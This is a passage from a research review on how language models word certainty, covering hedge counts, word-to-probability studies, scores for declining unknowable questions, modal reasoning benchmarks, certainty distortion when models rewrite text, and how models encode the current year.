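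Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also left "however" and "although" out of their list of hedges, because these words organise a text without weakening it. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), which scores the written reasons behind inflation forecasts, counts both as hedges, along with "but" and "if". The sentence "The eclipse peaks at 10:07, but check the local time if you're travelling" therefore contains two hedges by that paper's list and none by van Nuenen and Sachdeva's.

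The more careful list still does badly on claims about the future:

| Sentence | Hedges | Boosters |
|---|---|---|
| The eclipse reaches its maximum at 10:07 | 0 | 0 |
| A wins in 2028 | 0 | 0 |
| A has a 55% chance of winning | 0 | 0 |
| This ticket almost certainly won't win | 0 | 1 |
| The vote is on 7 May | 1 | 0 |

The first three sentences get the same counts, although the first is correct, the second presents an open claim as fixed and the third states the uncertainty exactly. The program counts a hedge in the last sentence because it ignores capital letters and mistakes the month "May" for the verb "may". These results don't count against the list's original use, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva warn that it may not transfer to other subjects.

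A language model can find hedges that no list contains. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives a prompt that tells the model to extract any phrase expressing confidence that would also fit a sentence on another topic, which would include "I wouldn't bet on it". But it isn't always clear whether a marker strengthens or weakens a claim. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) sorted the markers in four fine-tuning datasets into strengthening, weakening and ambiguous ones. Most were ambiguous in three of the four datasets.

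For the markers that do have a clear direction, Ulmer and colleagues use a statistic called Yule's Y to test whether boosters go with correct answers and hedges with wrong ones. The same formula would work for settled and open claims:

Y = (√(ad) − √(bc)) ÷ (√(ad) + √(bc))

Here a and b are the numbers of boosters on settled and open claims, and c and d are the corresponding numbers of hedges. If a model uses 40 boosters and 10 hedges on settled claims, and 10 boosters and 40 hedges on open ones, Y is (40 − 10) ÷ (40 + 10), or 0.6. A value of 1 means a perfect match, and −1 means a perfectly backwards one. Y is undefined for a model that never hedges, because the formula then divides zero by zero.

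The setting has to stay the same throughout the test. Ulmer and colleagues put 250 trivia questions to six commercial models and varied only the role the model was playing. When playing a citizen addressing a monarch, the models almost always expressed some uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. In a neutral setting, most used only one of the two, or neither. Their expression of uncertainty also varied with the subject of the question. This can mislead a comparison that ignores subject, because settled claims tend to be about astronomy and calendars, and open ones about politics and sport. A model that hedges more on politics than on astronomy, whatever the claim, would appear to separate settled claims from open ones.

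### What number a word stands for

Counting hedges treats "possibly" and "very likely" as the same, so researchers instead give each expression a probability. People disagree about these probabilities, and the studies that Ulmer and colleagues cite put "possible" anywhere from 17% to 89%. Averages over many people vary less, and several studies have compared them with the probabilities models assign to the same expressions.

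*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) compares how 94 people and ten models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, interpret expressions of uncertainty. The people and models read sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and estimated how probable Maria thought it was. The sentences combined 14 expressions with 60 statements that no reader could check. Each answer was scored by the share of people who had given the same number. Individual people averaged 17.6%, GPT-4 24.4% and Gemini 25.4%. Seven of the ten models matched people's answers significantly more often than a typical person did.

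The models did worse on statements they could check, such as trivia about capital cities. They were still asked what the speaker believed, so the truth of the statement shouldn't have mattered. But the six best models gave numbers that were 7.0 points lower on average for false statements than for true ones, and for "possible" the gap reached 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller bias.

Those models are old now, but anyone who uses a model to score wording should check for the same fault. Suppose the model under test writes "It's likely that the eclipse will happen" and "It's likely that A will win", using the same hedge for both. If the scoring model has information about the eclipse, it might score the first sentence higher, and the results would then show a difference that the tested model didn't express.

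*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested expressions of probability on their own, without statements. It gave 19 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5, eleven expressions from "impossible" to "certain", ten times each, and compared the probabilities they assigned with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the others somewhat higher probabilities than people did. The gap was again largest for "possible", which models put at about 51% and people at about 37%.

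The paper also includes a round-trip test, in which a model received a number, chose a word for it, and then, in a separate query, gave a number for that word. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Four models, all small, did worse than the 25-point error expected from answering 50 every time, so a table that converts words to numbers is useless for models like those.

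*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the values people give to 115 expressions with values inferred from GPT-4o's accuracy. GPT-4o answered science questions using such phrases, and the researchers fitted the values that best predicted whether its answers were right. People put "very likely" at 85% and "likely" at 66%, while the fitted values for GPT-4o were 36% and 0%. The 0% means roughly that GPT-4o tended to be wrong when it used "likely" on that quiz, perhaps in only a handful of answers. It doesn't mean that GPT-4o thinks "likely" means "impossible", so these results don't necessarily contradict the findings above.

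A model may understand a word as people do and still use it at the wrong times. A test of settled and open claims measures use, so neither kind of table can be applied to it directly. The fitted values come from questions whose answers already exist, where a hedge can only express missing knowledge. A hedge about the future can also express that the outcome is still open, so a weather forecaster who says rain is "likely" and is wrong a third of the time has used the word well.

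### Letting another model judge

A judge model can score the whole sentence instead of single words. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 4 Maverick to score 80 models' answers to exam questions this way. The judge rated how certain each answer sounded from 0 to 1. In the examples in its prompt, an answer that begins "I think" gets 0.8, one that names two possibilities gets 0.5, and "I don't know" gets 0.

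In a test much like Belem and colleagues', the judge read sentences with 13 different hedges and put the hedges in a sensible order. This supports the judge's ordering but is little evidence that 0.8 is the right number for "I think". In the main experiment, small models often ignored the instructions, and the judge tended to score their messy answers as uncertain. Many of those answers were also wrong, so the small models appeared to be expressing doubt when they were wrong.

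How to score refusals is a more basic problem. In Tao and colleagues' prompt, an answer that avoids the question scores 0. *MetaFaith* (2025) uses a similar prompt to score decisiveness but gives such an answer a 1. "Nobody can know yet who will win in 2028" would therefore count as maximally uncertain in one study and maximally decisive in the other. Both scores are defensible, since the sentence is firm about what can be known but doesn't predict a winner. For settled and open claims, it would be better to leave refusals out of the score and count them separately.

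Human ratings are an imperfect scale for certainty. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes an example in which five people rated how certain some sentences sounded, out of 100. They gave a plain statement that a meeting happened in South Carolina between 70 and 85, and "I'm positive that" followed by a town's founding year between 85 and 95. On that scale, "1 January 2030 is a Tuesday" would score lower than "I'm positive it's a Tuesday", although English speakers normally state settled facts in the plain present. One way around this is to have the judge compare sentences in pairs, which at least avoids giving each one a number.

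### Scoring the decision to answer

For decisions, the natural measure is Youden's J, which comes from medical testing. Aggarwal applies it to declining:

J = share of unknowable questions declined − share of answerable questions declined

The score is the share of unknowable questions a model refuses to answer minus the share of knowable questions it refuses, so a perfect model scores 1. "Unknowable" covers both open claims and fixed facts that nobody can look up, such as the number on a covered die. Without the subtraction, a model could score 1 by refusing everything.

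Aggarwal also worked out what some mindless strategies would score, which more papers should do. Three of them are in the first three rows here. The last row applies the third strategy to a better set of questions, assuming that "will" appears in all of its future questions and no others:

| Strategy | Unknowable declined | Answerable declined | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always decline | 100% | 100% | 0 |
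| Always answer | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Decline anything containing "will" | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| The same, on a set that mixes the tenses | 55% | 40% | 0.15 |

The third row comes from Aggarwal's own questions about cryptocurrency, sport and weather. The word "will" appeared in every unknowable question and in none of the answerable ones, so a search for that word would have scored higher than every leading model on the test.

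Other scores have similar flaws. Aggarwal had planned to use the percentage of right actions minus the percentage of wrong ones, with 42 as the score to beat. But the final test had 216 unknowable questions and 72 answerable ones, so a model could decline every question and score 75 − 25 = 50, and Aggarwal dropped the measure.

J also depends on what counts as declining. The models Aggarwal tested could choose to search the web, which would help with the cloud over Burgos but not with the cloud over Luxor. A search counted as a mistake on the unknowable questions because it couldn't help answer any of them. Counting it as declining would have raised the leading models' J from 0.27–0.45 to 0.36–0.62.

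A model may answer an open question with "about 52%". Aggarwal counts this as a failure to decline, and models did this 54.0% of the time on the share-price questions with the full panel. Only 7.5% of the responses gave a probability at least 15 points away from 50%. Whether the models did badly depends on which figure we use to judge them. Any answer might mislead someone who asked for a yes or no, but for most open claims an honest probability is better than a refusal. It is doubtful whether rain in ten days' time, one of Aggarwal's topics, counts as an open question, because weather models have a little skill at that range.

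### Crossing tense with knowability

The trick with "will" works because most unknowable questions are about the future and most answerable ones are about the present. A fair test has to break that link, by including future questions that anyone can answer and present ones that nobody can. Aggarwal built a set of 240 questions on this plan, to check whether a model trained to decline had merely learned to refuse the future tense (it hadn't). These are examples in the same style, with the number of questions of each kind:

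| | About the present or past | About the future |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | A jar holds three red balls and five blue ones. Are there more blue than red? (72) | It's 2:20, and an alarm will ring in 25 minutes. Will it ring before three? (48) |
| Unknowable | Someone has just rolled a fair die and covered it. Did it land on six? (54) | Someone is about to toss a fair coin. Will it land heads? (66) |

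The alarm and the covered die are the most useful questions for detecting a model that refuses anything about the future. Such a model gets both wrong, because it declines to answer about the alarm and guesses at the die. It still scores a J of 0.15 overall, because future questions make up a slightly larger share of the unknowable questions than of the knowable ones. Aggarwal therefore calculates J separately for each tense, which gives this strategy a score of 0.

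A model could still take a shortcut by learning to decline when it sees words like "fair", "hidden" or "covered", which often appear in the unknowable questions. A harder version would describe a covered die without using these words and put "fair" into some answerable questions.

This design tests a related but different question, whether a model knows what it can find out. A model should decline to answer about both the covered die and the coin, although the die has already landed and the coin hasn't been tossed. It could therefore score a perfect J without ever separating settled claims from open ones. The difference would appear only in the reasons it gives, such as "I can't see the die" for the die and "nobody has tossed it yet" for the coin.

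### A sketch of the missing test

A limited search found no study that compares the wording a model freely chooses for matched settled and open claims about the future. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a wider gap in the research, with most evaluations studying hedging, stated confidence or refusal separately, and often in only a few models.

What follows is a sketch of such a test, not an account of one that anybody has run. It would use four kinds of claim:

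| | Nearly certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | The Moon will cover the Sun at Luxor on 2 August 2027 | When the cup comes off, the die will show an even number |
| Open | This ticket won't win Saturday's jackpot | When the die lands, it will show an even number |

All four claims are about the future. The two claims in each column deserve almost the same probability, so if a model's wording differs between the rows, probability can't be the reason. If its wording differs only between the columns, the model is marking how likely the claims are, not whether they are settled. Many models might do this and still sound sensible on most questions. The die pair gives the clearest comparison because its topic and nearly all its words are the same. The other pair needs several topics on each side, so that a difference between astronomy and gambling isn't mistaken for a difference in settledness.

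The experimenters would ask the model to answer each question in one sentence, without mentioning confidence in the prompt. They would then ask it for a probability in new conversations, and in others give it the option to decline. Before a judge scored the hedges, they would replace the event with a blank ("It's likely that ___") so that the judge's own knowledge of eclipses couldn't affect the score. People would separately check for the present tense in open claims and for phrases that show what a claim is based on, such as "astronomers have calculated" or "the odds are".

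The test would need many questions, because a model that learned from human text may prefer "sure" to "chance" as weakly as the people in Ülkümen and colleagues' experiments did. By the usual statistical standards, detecting the difference between using a phrase 45% and 55% of the time takes roughly 390 independent answers of each kind. Asking one question 390 times wouldn't work, because the answers would mostly repeat each other.

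## Whether models choose and keep the right words of certainty

To express the difference between settled and open claims, a model has to use words like "may", "must" and "probably" correctly. Researchers have tested this with short stories, logic questions and rewriting tasks, but seldom with claims about the future.

### "May" or "has to"

In *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025) tested whether language models choose correctly between "has to" and "may". They wrote 150 stories like those psychologists use to test children, in which someone has hidden a toy in a red, a green or a blue box. If the clues rule out the red and green boxes, the toy has to be in the blue one. If they rule out only the red box, it may be in the blue one. Fifty of the stories were plain, fifty came after a worked example, and fifty were counterfactual,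 asking where a toy that is now in the red box would be if Tom hadn't moved it.

The models answered in one of three formats. They filled a gap in a sentence by writing "may" or "has to", filled the gap by giving a number that stood for the word, or compared two complete sentences and gave the number of the better one. A model that understands the words should do equally well in all three. The format had only small effects, which varied from model to model.

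Size had a much larger effect. Li and colleagues tested eight models, four with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and four with 70 or 72 billion:

| Model size | Accuracy | Both questions in a pair right |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 billion parameters | 51–72% | 2–45% |
| 70–72 billion parameters | 80–95% | 59–91% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% |

The last column shows what the researchers call paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model chose "has to" when the clues were sufficient and "may" when they weren't. It helps identify models that favour one word. Qwen2-7B had an accuracy of 51.2% but a paired accuracy of 2.4%, so it must have got exactly one question right in nearly 98% of pairs. It apparently gave the same answer whatever the clues.

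In all four model families, accuracy was higher when "has to" was correct. Li and colleagues conclude that the models have a weaker grasp of possibility than of necessity. A simple preference for "has to" would produce the same pattern, because it would raise accuracy when "has to" is correct and lower it otherwise. Either way, the models typically err by saying that the toy has to be in the blue box when it could be in the green one. A model that made the same error about an open claim would present it as settled.

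All eight models date from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The best of them already scored 95%, close to the 97–100% that adults scored in an earlier study with similar stories.

In the second experiment, the models read stories and completed sentences about them with "know", "believe" or "doubt". In one story, Ella leaves the patio and Hunter then moves a pear from a bottle to an envelope. The sentences included "I _ the pear is in the envelope" and "I _ Ella will look for the pear in the bottle". The smaller models chose correctly 36–57% of the time and the larger ones 61–73%, compared with 33% for guessing. Each of the 30 stories had eight such sentences, and no model got all eight right in more than 5.6% of cases.

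The models were much more accurate about where the pear was than about where someone would look for it. This is the study's closest comparison of settled and open claims, since the pear is already in the envelope and Ella hasn't started looking. But the answer key seems to require "know" for facts and "believe" for well-supported predictions about people. Many English speakers would say "I know Ella will look in the bottle", so some answers marked wrong may be acceptable.

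"May" and "must" also have meanings unrelated to certainty. "Alex must be at school" can mean that Alex is required to be there or that Alex is almost certainly there. In *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven small or old models represent the two meanings differently. When the preceding sentence made the meaning clear, the largest model, Pythia 6.9B, had the right meaning for 95% of uses of "may" and 93% of uses of "must". Models trained on only about five million words scored between 38% and 74%. The ambiguity is also a problem for researchers, because a program that counts every "may" as a hedge will count "Voters may register until October", which expresses permission, not doubt.

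### What follows from "probably"

If Savir will probably be at the party, it follows that Savir might be there, but not that Savir will certainly be there. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) uses 14,320 yes-or-no questions built from 13 patterns of this kind, ten valid and three invalid. One invalid pattern goes from "Savir will probably be there" and "Ashwin will probably be there" to "Both will probably be there." If each has a 60% chance of coming and they decide independently, the chance that both come is only 36%.

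Every question had a plain form ("Is it true that...?") and a negated form ("Is it false that...?"), which reverses the correct answer. Hasan and colleagues calculated each model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was yes and those whose correct answer was no. They used the lower figure, which they call the floor, as the model's score. A model that always answers yes gets 0%, and random guessing gets 50%.

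Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 50%. Most leaned towards yes or towards no whatever the question was. These are five of them:

| Model | Valid, plain | Invalid, plain | Valid, negated | Invalid, negated | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 98% | 76% | 37% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 65% | 64% | 49% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 87% | 76% | 25% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67% | 89% | 71% | 24% | 46% |
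| Qwen3 0.6B | 100% | 3% | 16% | 88% | 10% |

Qwen3 0.6B answered yes to nearly every question, which still made it right 54.8% of the time overall. The stronger models did much better on the plain questions than their floor scores suggest. Gemma 4 31B was almost perfect on them, and Claude Opus 4.7 was right nearly 90% of the time. Both made most of their errors on negated questions.

Some of those questions are ambiguous. Accuracy across all the models fell to 29% for "Does it not follow that...?" People often use that phrasing to invite agreement, so "yes" can mean "yes, it follows". Replacing "incorrect" or "invalid" with "not correct" or "not valid" cut average accuracy from 52% to 34%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 61 points. I don't think a model's answer to such a question is good evidence of how well it understands "probably".

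The bias also appears without negation. On the plain questions alone, only 10 of the 29 models beat a coin flip on both valid and invalid patterns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted about a third of the invalid conclusions, so it sometimes treated a weaker word as if it supported a stronger claim. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, and the same models would probably do better with it on. A few items are also flawed because they are ambiguous. "Savir must be at the party" can state a duty, and on that reading it doesn't imply that Savir will probably turn up.

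Many of these questions are about the future, since the party hasn't happened yet. But the prompt always supplies the word of certainty, so the model has to work out what follows from "probably" without judging whether it was the right word for Savir's plans.

### Impossible or only improbable

Some claims are settled because the event can't happen. Two papers from 2025 used the probabilities that models assign to sentences to test whether models separate impossible events from merely unlikely ones, and their results seem to conflict.

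Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, wrote 70 phrases with endings of four kinds. Someone can chill a drink using ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (inconceivable, because the phrase makes no sense). For each ending they calculated the surprisal, which is higher when the model finds the ending less likely:

surprisal = −log P(ending, given the beginning)

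In all five language models the researchers tested, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 70B, average surprisal rose in the expected order from probable to inconceivable. The differences remained after they allowed for how common each ending is. A simpler program that only counts word sequences in a huge body of text couldn't separate the four kinds.

*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by pairing an impossible word that suited the topic with a possible one that didn't. For example, an explorer could in principle give a car a parking ticket and a brake couldn't, but brakes have more to do with cars. On such pairs, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. Size didn't help, as no model in the Pythia family, which runs from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, rose above chance on these pairs at any point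 in training.

The two results are compatible. Hu and colleagues compared averages over endings they hadn't chosen to mislead the models, and Michaelov and colleagues also found that models did well when the possible event was a typical one. A sentence's probability depends on how likely anyone is to write it, including whether its words belong together, and not only on whether the event could happen. The papers also mean different things by "impossible". Chilling a drink with fire breaks the laws of physics, whereas a brake that writes parking tickets does something only a person can do.

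Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, who class the brake as inconceivable, looked inside the models instead. They took pairs of sentences from two categories, recorded the model's internal activity at the final full stop of each, and averaged the differences:

v = average of (activity for a sentence in category A − activity for its partner in category B)

To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence lay further in the direction of v. In models with at least two billion parameters, this worked at least as well as comparing sentence probabilities, including on misleading pairs like the explorer and the brake. Those models therefore contain information about what is possible that their sentence probabilities don't fully reflect.

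People can also distinguish between categories of events that they rate as about equally likely. In Hu and colleagues' study, 149 people sorted phrases into categories, and their labels matched the researchers' for 63% of the impossible phrases and 83% of the inconceivable ones. But when another 50 people rated how likely the events were, from 0 to 100, the averages were 5.0 for the impossible events and 4.2 for the inconceivable ones, too close to distinguish the categories. The eclipse and the losing lottery ticket similarly belong to different categories but have nearly the same probability.

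These studies cover at most half of what "settled" means, because they compare events that can't happen with events that might, and leave out events that are bound to happen. Their impossible events are also strange, whereas a settled claim can be false and still sound ordinary. For example, "1 January 2030 will be a Monday" breaks no law of nature, and detecting the error takes arithmetic.

### Whether hedges follow a model's own confidence

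A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still consistently, for instance whenever its confidence is around 60%. A reader who learned this pattern could then interpret the model's hedges. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions.

The researchers estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by having it answer the same question several more times:

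confidence = 1 − share of the extra answers that contradict the sentence

They then averaged this confidence over all the sentences in which a model used a given hedge. If the average for "probably" was 0.8, that was the word's value for that model on those questions.

The values were fairly accurate on new questions from the same set, differing from the model's actual confidence by 0.08 to 0.16 on average. On a different set, the error was 0.12 to 0.29. Most models kept their hedges in roughly the same order across sets, with rank correlations of 0.68 or more, but these correlations include "no hedge" as one of the expressions. Leaving it out cut the correlation from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it made no difference for Qwen3-1.7B. So for most models, whether they hedged was more informative than which hedge they chose.

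This measure of confidence would work poorly for open claims. A model that names candidate A every time someone asks who will win the 2028 election never contradicts itself, so it gets a confidence of 1. So does a model that replies "A has about a 55% chance" every time, although that answer expresses a lot of doubt. Consistency across repeated answers is a reasonable guide to whether a model knows a fact, but not to whether the fact exists yet. A model could match its hedges to this measure perfectly and still say, without a hedge, that A will win.

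### Putting a forecast into words

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* uses a task closer to forecasting. Nine models received 100 simulated estimates of the probability of an event, such as a catastrophic flood in a region next year. They had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how firm the estimate was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

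The score, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how consistently a model used stronger phrases for higher numbers, with a penalty for phrases it never used. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood, and its phrases were on average within 0.08 of the probabilities experts attach to them. The next best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78. On the firmness of the estimate, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 and no model exceeded 0.40. Nearly all the models defaulted to phrases such as "somewhat certain".

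The design of the test may partly explain the low scores for firmness. Under the formula used to simulate the estimates, even the vaguest set had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, and the firmest had less than 1. Each prompt contained a single set, so it gave no indication that a spread of 7 points was the widest in the experiment and was meant to be called "completely uncertain". "Somewhat certain" seems a fair description of that spread. GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 when the researchers scored the phrases against the spread of the estimates rather than the amount of data behind them.

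The six scenarios included a possible flood next year, which is open, and a patient who may have cancer, which is already a fact one way or the other. The researchers found no consistent pattern across scenarios. But they had given the models the probabilities in both cases, so there was little reason for the wording to differ. The likelihood result shows that GPT-5.4 can choose a suitable phrase for a forecast when it is given the probability.

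### What rewriting does to certainty

People often ask models to summarise or simplify someone else's writing, and the original author has usually chosen the hedges with some care. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a rewrite changes the certainty of the original. In one example, a radiology report gives chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for a feature on an X-ray, but a paraphrase by Qwen3 8B gives it as the actual explanation.

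They used GPT-5.4-mini as a judge to measure such changes on a large scale. It was given the original and the rewrite side by side, labelled only A and B, and rated which expressed more certainty on a five-point scale from "clearly A" to "clearly B". It rated every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two ratings favoured different texts, the pair counted as a tie, and if they differed only in strength, the milder rating was used. The distortion rate is the share of rewrites that the judge rated more certain or less certain than the original, even slightly.

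The researchers checked the judge against 129 people on 240 pairs. The people agreed with each other only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's verdicts correlated at 0.47 with the average opinion, compared with 0.34 for a typical person. The judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for one human rater, but certainty is evidently hard to judge, and a single verdict of "slightly more certain" doesn't mean much.

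The originals were 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, half of them chosen because they contained a hedge or similar expression. Five models paraphrased both kinds. They also rewrote the findings as if for *The New York Times* and simplified the radiology sentences for patients. These are the distortion rates:

| Model | Findings, paraphrased | Findings, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified |
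|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 38% | 44% | 26% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 75% | 29% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60% | 75% | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43% | 58% | 31% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64% | 69% | 38% | 26% |

Human-written news articles about the same findings had a rate of 24%. The comparison is loose, because journalists had other information and aims, but it suggests that the models weren't simply copying the habits of science journalism.

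Most of the models added certainty more often than they removed it. On the scientific findings, the ratio of additions to removals was 1.5 to 2 for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 8B, and about 1 for GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3. On radiology, it was 1.5 to 3 for every model except Llama 3.3, which removed certainty more often than it added it. This imbalance isn't only because tentative sentences have more room to become firmer. All the models except GPT-5.4-nano strengthened 50–75% of the most tentative scientific sentences but weakened only 20–50% of the most confident ones.

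Larger models from the same companies still changed the certainty of many findings when rewriting them as news. Claude Opus 4.7 did this to 56% of the findings, Gemini 3.5 Flash to 70% and GPT-5.4 to 46%. The direction of the changes varied. GPT-5.4 made 15% of the findings more certain and so made about 31% less certain, which means it understated certainty more often than it exaggerated it on this task.

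Belem and colleagues also had models paraphrase their own paraphrases, up to five times, and compared each version with the original. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. With radiology sentences, the changes accumulated. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five. Across the models, this share rose by 13 to 20 percentage points between the first and fifth rounds, while the share that became less certain hardly changed. One possible reason is that the radiology sentences had about three times as many hedges and similar expressions per hundred words, so the models had more left to remove in later rounds.

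Rewrites of whole documents also raised certainty more often than they lowered it. In rewrites of 500 academic abstracts, 15–25% of the claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. In complete radiology reports, only 2–5% of the claims changed in certainty. The researchers checked this version of the judge less thoroughly, so these figures are more tentative.

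Instructions reduced the distortion somewhat. Belem and colleagues first told the models to preserve the meaning, then added an instruction to include nothing unsupported, and then one to preserve the level of certainty. With all three instructions, the average distortion rate for scientific findings fell from 51% to 40% for paraphrases and from 64% to 42% for news. Only the instruction about certainty made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, and around 40% of the rewrites still changed it. Removing the randomness from the models' choice of words made the distortion worse.

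The cause isn't clear. The researchers found almost no relationship between a model's own view of a claim and how it changed the wording, which is evidence against the idea that models strengthen claims they already believe. Other possible causes are habits learned from journalism and fine-tuning that rewards confident answers.

None of these texts is a forecast. A radiologist's "may" is about a patient who already has the disease or doesn't, and a scientific finding is usually a general claim about how things work. These results don't establish that models also turn "will probably" into "will", though it is reasonable to worry that they do. Belem and colleagues name financial writing among the subjects still to test.

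Company reports would be a good place to test whether models keep the right words of certainty, because they contain many "forward-looking statements", as US securities law calls them, such as "we expect revenue to grow". *Decision Models for Financial NLP* (Liu, Huang and Yang, 2026) tested whether models can recognise these statements. Jev and GPT-6 Luna sorted 1,000 sentences from annual reports into specific statements about the future, vague ones, and sentences that weren't about the future. They were right 80% and 78% of the time, compared with 92% for a smaller model trained for the task. Both had particular trouble with the vague statements, of which Jev identified 65% and GPT-6 Luna 53%. Recognising such statements is a useful first step, but a model could do it perfectly and still shorten "we expect revenue to grow" to "revenue will grow".

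### Why a good score isn't evidence about the future

The better recent models seem to handle modal words fairly well when given the evidence. They can tell what follows from "probably", at least when the question is straightforward, and GPT-5.4 can match a phrase to a probability. They are less reliable at choosing between hedges or keeping someone else's hedge unchanged.

Most of this evidence concerns facts that are already fixed, such as where a toy is, what an X-ray shows or the answer to a quiz question. In the tests about the future, the prompt gives the level of certainty, as a word in the party questions and as numbers in the flood forecasts. Someone who asks a chatbot about an eclipse or an election doesn't provide this information, so the model has to work out for itself whether the outcome is already settled. None of these scores measure how well it does that.

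Moving the hidden-toy story into the future wouldn't fix this. Suppose Tom hasn't hidden the toy yet and is going to use either the green box or the blue one. "May" is still the right word, so a model could choose it correctly in both stories without detecting that the toy's location is settled in only one. English marks that difference in the rest of the sentence, with "may be in the blue box" for the toy Tom has hidden and "may end up in the blue box" for the one he hasn't. To choose between those phrases, a model has to distinguish events before the present from events after it.

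## Where models place the line between past and future

To separate past from future, a model needs a date to treat as the present. People use models months or years after their training cutoff, often without giving the date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested which year models treat as the present by looking at the verb tense they chose after a given year and by asking them what year it was.

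### The year in the verb and the year in the answer

In the tense test, which the researchers call associative, they give a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 2031 there", and record the probabilities of five possible next words. They count "was" and "were" as past. They group "is", "are" and "will" as present or future, because the present tense can also refer to the future, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled".

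Suppose a model gives "will" 62%, "is" 14%, "are" 12%, "was" 5% and "were" 2% (these numbers are invented). The present and future verbs add up to 88% and the past ones to 7%, so the model treats 2031 as a year that isn't over. The researchers repeat this for every year from 1950 to 2050. The model's associative current year is the first one for which:

P(was) + P(were) < P(is) + P(are) + P(will)

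In 13 base models, which have had no fine-tuning, the tense-based year was within about ten months of the end of the training data on average. An older method tests a model on versions of the same texts from different months and picks the month whose version the model predicts best. That method was off by 2.7 years. The tense-based year was exactly right for four models, a year late for one, and one or two years early for the other eight. The early errors are consistent with the shortage of training text about the last months before a cutoff.

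The result held for six other openings. The researchers also tried twelve sentences with the verb before the year, such as "The election was contentious in 2024" and the same sentence with "is". Both versions became more probable up to the cutoff and then dropped sharply. This is better evidence of where the years in the training data end than of a switch in tense.

The second test, called declarative, averaged the answers to ten requests such as "As of today, what is the year?" It was run on OLMo2, a family of models with public training data that ends in 2023. Before fine-tuning, the average answer was between 2011 and 2016, and one model's answers varied by about 15 years depending on the wording. After supervised fine-tuning, every request produced 2023.

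The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning of the smaller model, OLMo2 1B, with altered data. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model still answered consistently, but gave the year 2021. When they added 200 to every year in the data, it answered 2223. Fine-tuning therefore seems to teach a model both to answer the question consistently and which year to give.

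### A single direction that controls the tense

To see how a year affects the verb, the researchers examined OLMo2 7B's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent each piece of text at each layer. They looked for a single direction in these activations that encodes the tense.

They began with pairs of prompts such as "In 1950, there" and "In 2100, there", using years from 1000 to 4000 and only prompts for which the model already chose the right tense. They then picked one layer and one piece of text, and replaced the part of the first prompt's activation that lies along a direction v with the corresponding part from the second:

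new activation = a₁ + (v·a₂ − v·a₁)v

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two activations, v has length one, and v·a measures how far an activation extends along v. If v encodes the tense, the model should continue "In 1950, there" with "will" after the swap, although the prompt still contains 1950. A program adjusted v over 20,480 pairs until the swap produced the second prompt's tense as often as possible. The researchers then tested v on 1,024 new pairs, and repeated the search for every layer and every piece of text in the prompt.

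The search succeeded from layer 4 to layer 22, at the final digit of the year, which is a separate piece because OLMo2 splits "2002" into "200" and "2". A random direction produced the right tense in only 14% of pairs, the share in which both years required the same tense. A search in a model with random parameters failed completely. Swapping in the activation from a phrase like "In Amsterdam, there" mostly failed too, so the direction has something to do with years in particular.

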